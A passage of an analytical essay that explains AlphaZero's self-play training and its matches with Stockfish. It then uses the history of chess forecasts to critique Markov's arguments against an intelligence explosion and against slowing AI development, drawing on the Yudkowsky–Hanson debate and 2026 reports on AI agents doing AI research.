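AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network trained for each game. The network takes a position and produces p, a list of move probabilities, and v, a prediction of the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

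The program then plays itself. Before each move it runs 800 trials of Monte Carlo tree search, guided by p and v. The share of trials that each move receives forms a second list of probabilities, π, and the program picks its move at random in those proportions. A little added noise makes it try moves that it would otherwise ignore. When the game ends, the rules supply the actual result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

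l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term penalises a gap between the network's move probabilities, p, and those from the search, π. If the search gave 600 trials to one move and 200 to another, π is (0.75, 0.25). If the network had rated the two moves equally, the term is 0.69, and it falls to its minimum of 0.56 when p matches π. The last term discourages very large weights, which helps keep the network from memorising its games.

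The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. Training makes the network imitate the search, so the next search starts from a better network. The real game results keep this process from producing evaluations that are consistent with each other but wrong, a problem Samuel had to guard against.

AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best network so far, and replaced that network only when a new one won 55% of the games against it. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually. It also stopped using the symmetry of the Go board, because chess pawns move in only one direction. Since chess games can be drawn, it predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning.

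In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, after four hours of training. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games. This speed is less remarkable given that DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games and 64 more to train the networks. A single chip would have needed about five years to generate the same games.

### The matches with Stockfish

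In 2017 the trained AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. Silver and colleagues compare this selectivity to Shannon's 1950 proposal, and AlphaZero does resemble his type B. But AlphaZero learned its rule for choosing moves from millions of games, whereas Kotok and Botvinnik had to write theirs.

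Silver and colleagues also suggest why a neural network might work better with Monte Carlo tree search than with alpha-beta. A network sometimes misjudges a position badly. Alpha-beta can carry one such error back to the current move, but Monte Carlo tree search averages the evaluations of many positions, so errors tend to cancel out.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the match. Each side had exactly one minute per move, which made Stockfish's time management useless, although its programmers had put a lot of work into making it spend longer on critical moves. A critic quoted on Lichess, a chess site, added that this version of Stockfish was a year old, ran on an unusual number of threads and had far too little memory for its table of stored positions. The critic also called the "4 hours of learning" highly misleading. ChessBase's *Alpha Zero comparing orang utans and apples*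 called it odd that 25 of AlphaZero's 28 wins came with White, a much greater advantage than White normally has.

DeepMind answered most of this in December 2018 with a match of 1,000 games. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reports that each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and that Stockfish managed its own time and ran on a setup from a leading computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with an opening book. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, but lost with a thirtieth.

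The critics had a point about the size of the margin, however. AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57% in the second. On the Elo chess rating scale, its lead fell from about 100 points to about 50, though longer games also tend to produce more draws. The two programs still ran on different kinds of hardware, AlphaZero on four AI chips and Stockfish on 44 ordinary processor cores, and there is no obvious way to compare them fairly.

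The strongest chess engines now use both search and learned evaluation. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search but has replaced its handmade evaluation function with a neural network small enough to evaluate millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero more closely, with a larger network and a tree search that examines far fewer positions.

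## What Markov concludes about AI progress

In the December 2025 interview with Наука и инновации, Markov said he expects AI systems to keep improving, doubts that they will improve themselves out of human control, and considers a deliberate slowdown dangerous. The magazine introduced him as the creator of SmarThink, but he did not discuss chess or Go, or the older disputes about what they show. The record of game programs is still a useful check on his views, because people have made forecasts about chess since the 1950s and most of them have had time to fail or come true.

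### Winters and a missed forecast

Markov is somewhat ironic about the popular division of AI history into "springs" of enthusiasm and "winters" in which progress stops. He points out that in the 1970s, usually counted as a winter, researchers built the first convolutional neural networks, the kind that later set off the deep learning boom in image recognition. They also made progress in machine reading of text, and the Stanford Research Institute did advanced work on speech, dialogue and robot control. Markov accepts the word "winter" only in the sense that public attention had moved elsewhere.

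Chess supports his view, since Kaissa and its American rivals improved a good deal in that decade. But the usual story is mostly about money and disappointed hopes. In his 1973 report for Britain's research funders, James Lighthill called the results of 25 years of chess programming discouraging, because the best programs played only as well as good club amateurs. The report led to deep cuts in the country's AI research. Markov's list corrects the usual story but doesn't refute it, because funders can lose faith while research is going well.

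The best-known failed prediction came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, who wrote in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Ten years later the best program, Greenblatt's, had the rating of a strong beginner. Deep Blue beat Kasparov almost forty years after the prediction.

Simon and Newell were wrong about the method as well as the date. With Cliff Shaw, they had written a program that searched selectively, looking for moves that served a goal such as protecting the king or controlling the centre. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, their sharpest critic, reported that it lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. The machine that eventually beat the world champion relied on full search and on chips far faster than any available in 1958. But concluding from the missed deadline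 that computers would never beat the champion was a worse mistake than Simon and Newell's.

Newell and Simon also misjudged what a win would mean. In another 1958 paper, they and Shaw wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor", but Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, could not play checkers.

John McCarthy, whose side lost the 1966–67 match to Moscow, criticized how people had pursued computer chess. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review published soon after Kasparov's defeat, he recalled Kronrod's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is simple and quick to study. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly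 "very fast fruit flies".

McCarthy argued that human players divide a position into parts, think about each one and then consider how they interact, while chess programs treated the board as a whole and made up for this with millions of times as much computation. He thought Go exposed this weakness, since Go programs were still poor despite considerable effort.

This complaint applies only partly to AlphaZero, which examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish and used a method that worked for three games with little change. But it needed 44 million training games, many more than any person could play, and nobody designed it to explain how people understand a position. McCarthy wanted researchers to learn about the mechanisms of thought from chess, and the complaint still holds on that point.

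### Trend lines and limits

Markov told the magazine that the exponential curves people like to draw for AI often make no sense. His example is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) in a model. This number alone is a poor guide to performance, because a huge model trained briefly or on little data will perform miserably.

A formula from DeepMind makes the same point. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted the prediction error of language models with

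L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E, A and B are constants. Making N larger shrinks only the middle term. If D stays the same, the last term stays too, however large the model becomes.

The small exponents also show why returns diminish. Ten times as much text roughly halves the last term, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase. Chess programmers had seen a similar pattern. A machine nearly 300 times as fast as Deep Thought could search only about three plies deeper. But those three plies mattered a great deal against Kasparov, and a small drop in a language model's prediction error can also make a large difference to what it can do.

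Markov expects the same combination of shrinking returns and continued progress. Adding more data and computing power is still the easiest way to improve a model, he says, but this cannot go on for long. The supply of digitised data grows more slowly than computing power, and electricity generation cannot expand as fast as training budgets have. He expects researchers to get more out of existing data, for example by generating synthetic data, changing the order of the training material, or having several models work together. He thinks a market correction is probably inevitable in some areas, but another AI winter is not, because AI is already part of search engines, phone cameras and other everyday products.

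He separates these engineering problems from limits that no engineer can remove without a revision of physics. He names three:

- Bremermann's limit, which in its modern form is the Margolus–Levitin theorem, caps the speed of computation for a given amount of energy. For one kilogram of matter, Bremermann's figure is about 10^50 bits a second.
- Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.
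- Algorithmic complexity concerns the number of steps that a problem requires. Some problems need so many that faster hardware hardly helps.

From these he concludes that nobody can increase the intellectual power of a system without end.

### The argument against an explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war and wrote about computer chess, described the intelligence explosion in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

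Markov calls this scenario unrealisable "for a number of quite objective reasons" and describes it as slightly unscientific fiction. He does not list the reasons. The most likely ones are the physical limits he mentioned just before, but those do not establish that the scenario is unrealisable.

One problem is that these limits are far away. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. That is over 200 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, engineers could still improve energy efficiency more than 200,000-fold. Markov himself mentions that the human brain runs on 20 watts, which suggests that today's electronics are far from the physical limits.

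The more basic problem is that a ceiling determines where growth ends, and an explosion is a claim about how fast it gets there. Suppose AI systems do all AI research, and their ability A grows according to

dA/dt = cA^k.

The constant c sets the initial pace, and k measures how much a better system speeds up further improvement. In this example, the first doubling takes a year and the ceiling is 17 doublings away, a factor of about 130,000. If k = 1, every doubling takes a year and the systems reach the ceiling in 17 years. If k = 0.5, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the systems' ability to find them. Each doubling then takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, and reaching the ceiling takes about 870 years. If k = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and the systems reach the ceiling in about three years and five months.

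All three cases have the same ceiling. This is a toy model, since ability has no agreed unit and k may not stay constant, but it shows that the dispute is about k and that physics does not settle it.

The objection from algorithmic complexity has a similar weakness, because a system does not need perfect solutions to do better than people. Shannon estimated that chess has 10^120 lines of play, too many to check them all, yet programs far surpassed the best human players without an exhaustive search.

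Markov's remarks about data, electricity and shrinking returns could support better arguments, because these affect speed. An AI system that designs a better chip still has to wait for a factory to make it and a power station to run it. But Markov expects engineers to overcome the energy problem in time and progress to continue. These bottlenecks make a very fast explosion less likely but not impossible.

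### AlphaGo Zero and the speed of progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this at length online in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve very quickly and leave everyone else behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many organisations gradually accumulating specialised tools and knowledge. They returned to the subject in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero.

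In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky cited the program as evidence for his side of the debate over "foom", his word for a sudden rise in ability. AlphaGo Zero became stronger without any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, which counted against the idea that accumulated human knowledge would slow AI down. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional in an even game to being far beyond any human player. Yudkowsky noted that this took only a better and simpler design, without an AI system redesigning itself.

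Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists better than anyone, and linear regression predicts better than people do in many fields. None of these tools had brought general human-level AI close. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted that it was the last one needed, or even close to the last.

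Yudkowsky's point about human knowledge is strong for Go but much harder to extend to other subjects, because AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator. The rules were enough to determine who had won each of the millions of games it played. To find out whether a drug works or a new training method is any good, a program has to run an experiment, which takes time and money. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and thought it dangerous to rely on, since an AI system might also learn from experiments and human writings much faster than people do.

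AlphaGo Zero's learning curve doesn't settle the question either. Its rating rose quickly during the first day or so of training and then flattened. The program improved only at Go, and the learning method that DeepMind's researchers had written stayed the same. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve the method too.

Language models have since provided some support for both sides. They learn from an enormous body of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. But most of them share one basic design, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The same design now works across many subjects, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

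### AI systems that do AI research

Companies that use AI in their own research provide more direct evidence about self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven months after Markov's interview, estimates how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) finish research work without help. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

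The agents' success rate varied widely by task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

These figures show that part of the loop Good described already exists. AI systems do a real share of the work that produces their successors and can finish nearly half of these tasks alone. Markov described models learning to improve themselves as part of an unrealisable scenario, but such self-improvement now looks much less like fiction than the runaway growth that is supposed to follow it.

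They don't show how much faster AI is improving as a result. Suppose tasks of this length took up half of a researcher's time, and agents did 46% of them instantly, without taking any of the researcher's time. The researcher would save 23% of the working day and could do the same work about 1.3 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.23) ≈ 1.3). Even if such tasks took up the whole day, the work would go less than twice as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because people choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results. It could also be larger, because agents can work in parallel and run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for.

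Agents also need computing power, which limits how many of them a company can run. Udinmwen puts the heaviest users' bills at $23,000 a day. A single success rate also can't show whether progress is speeding up. Evidence of an explosion would be a series of improvements that came faster and faster because AI systems contributed to them.

### Whether to slow down

Markov told Наука и инновации that the serious risks of AI come from flawed systems that make decisions about people, not from what the public imagines. One of his examples is the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software reported shortfalls that did not exist. Staff had to cover them out of their own income, and some went to prison. He would like people to be able to appeal decisions made by algorithms, and he favors strict certification where mistakes are dangerous, as in driverless vehicles. But he opposes a single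 law for all AI, which he compares to a law regulating matrix multiplication.

Markov argues that holding AI back would be a "collective lobotomy" that left humanity less able to deal with every other threat. In the nineteenth century, he says, nobody could have destroyed humanity, even by setting off all the gunpowder in the world. Nuclear weapons changed that, and biotechnology has added to the danger. Human intelligence has hardly changed in the meantime, so in his view people need tools that help them think. He also compares stopping technological progress to braking sharply at enormous speed.

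OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, drew the opposite conclusion in September 2026. He warned that faster progress was creating new dangers, and called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Markov is right that a delay can do harm, for example by holding up useful medical or security research, and that discussions of AI risk often leave this out. But his braking comparison is an argument against a sudden stop, and Pachocki asked for a slowdown. Markov also credits safety rules and checks and balances with reducing the danger from nuclear technology, which is a reason to take similar controls on AI seriously. His claim that AI is "on our side" against other threats assumes that people will keep control of it. He is confident of that partly because he has ruled out an intelligence explosion,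 but his argument against one is weak, and so his case against slowing down is weaker too.
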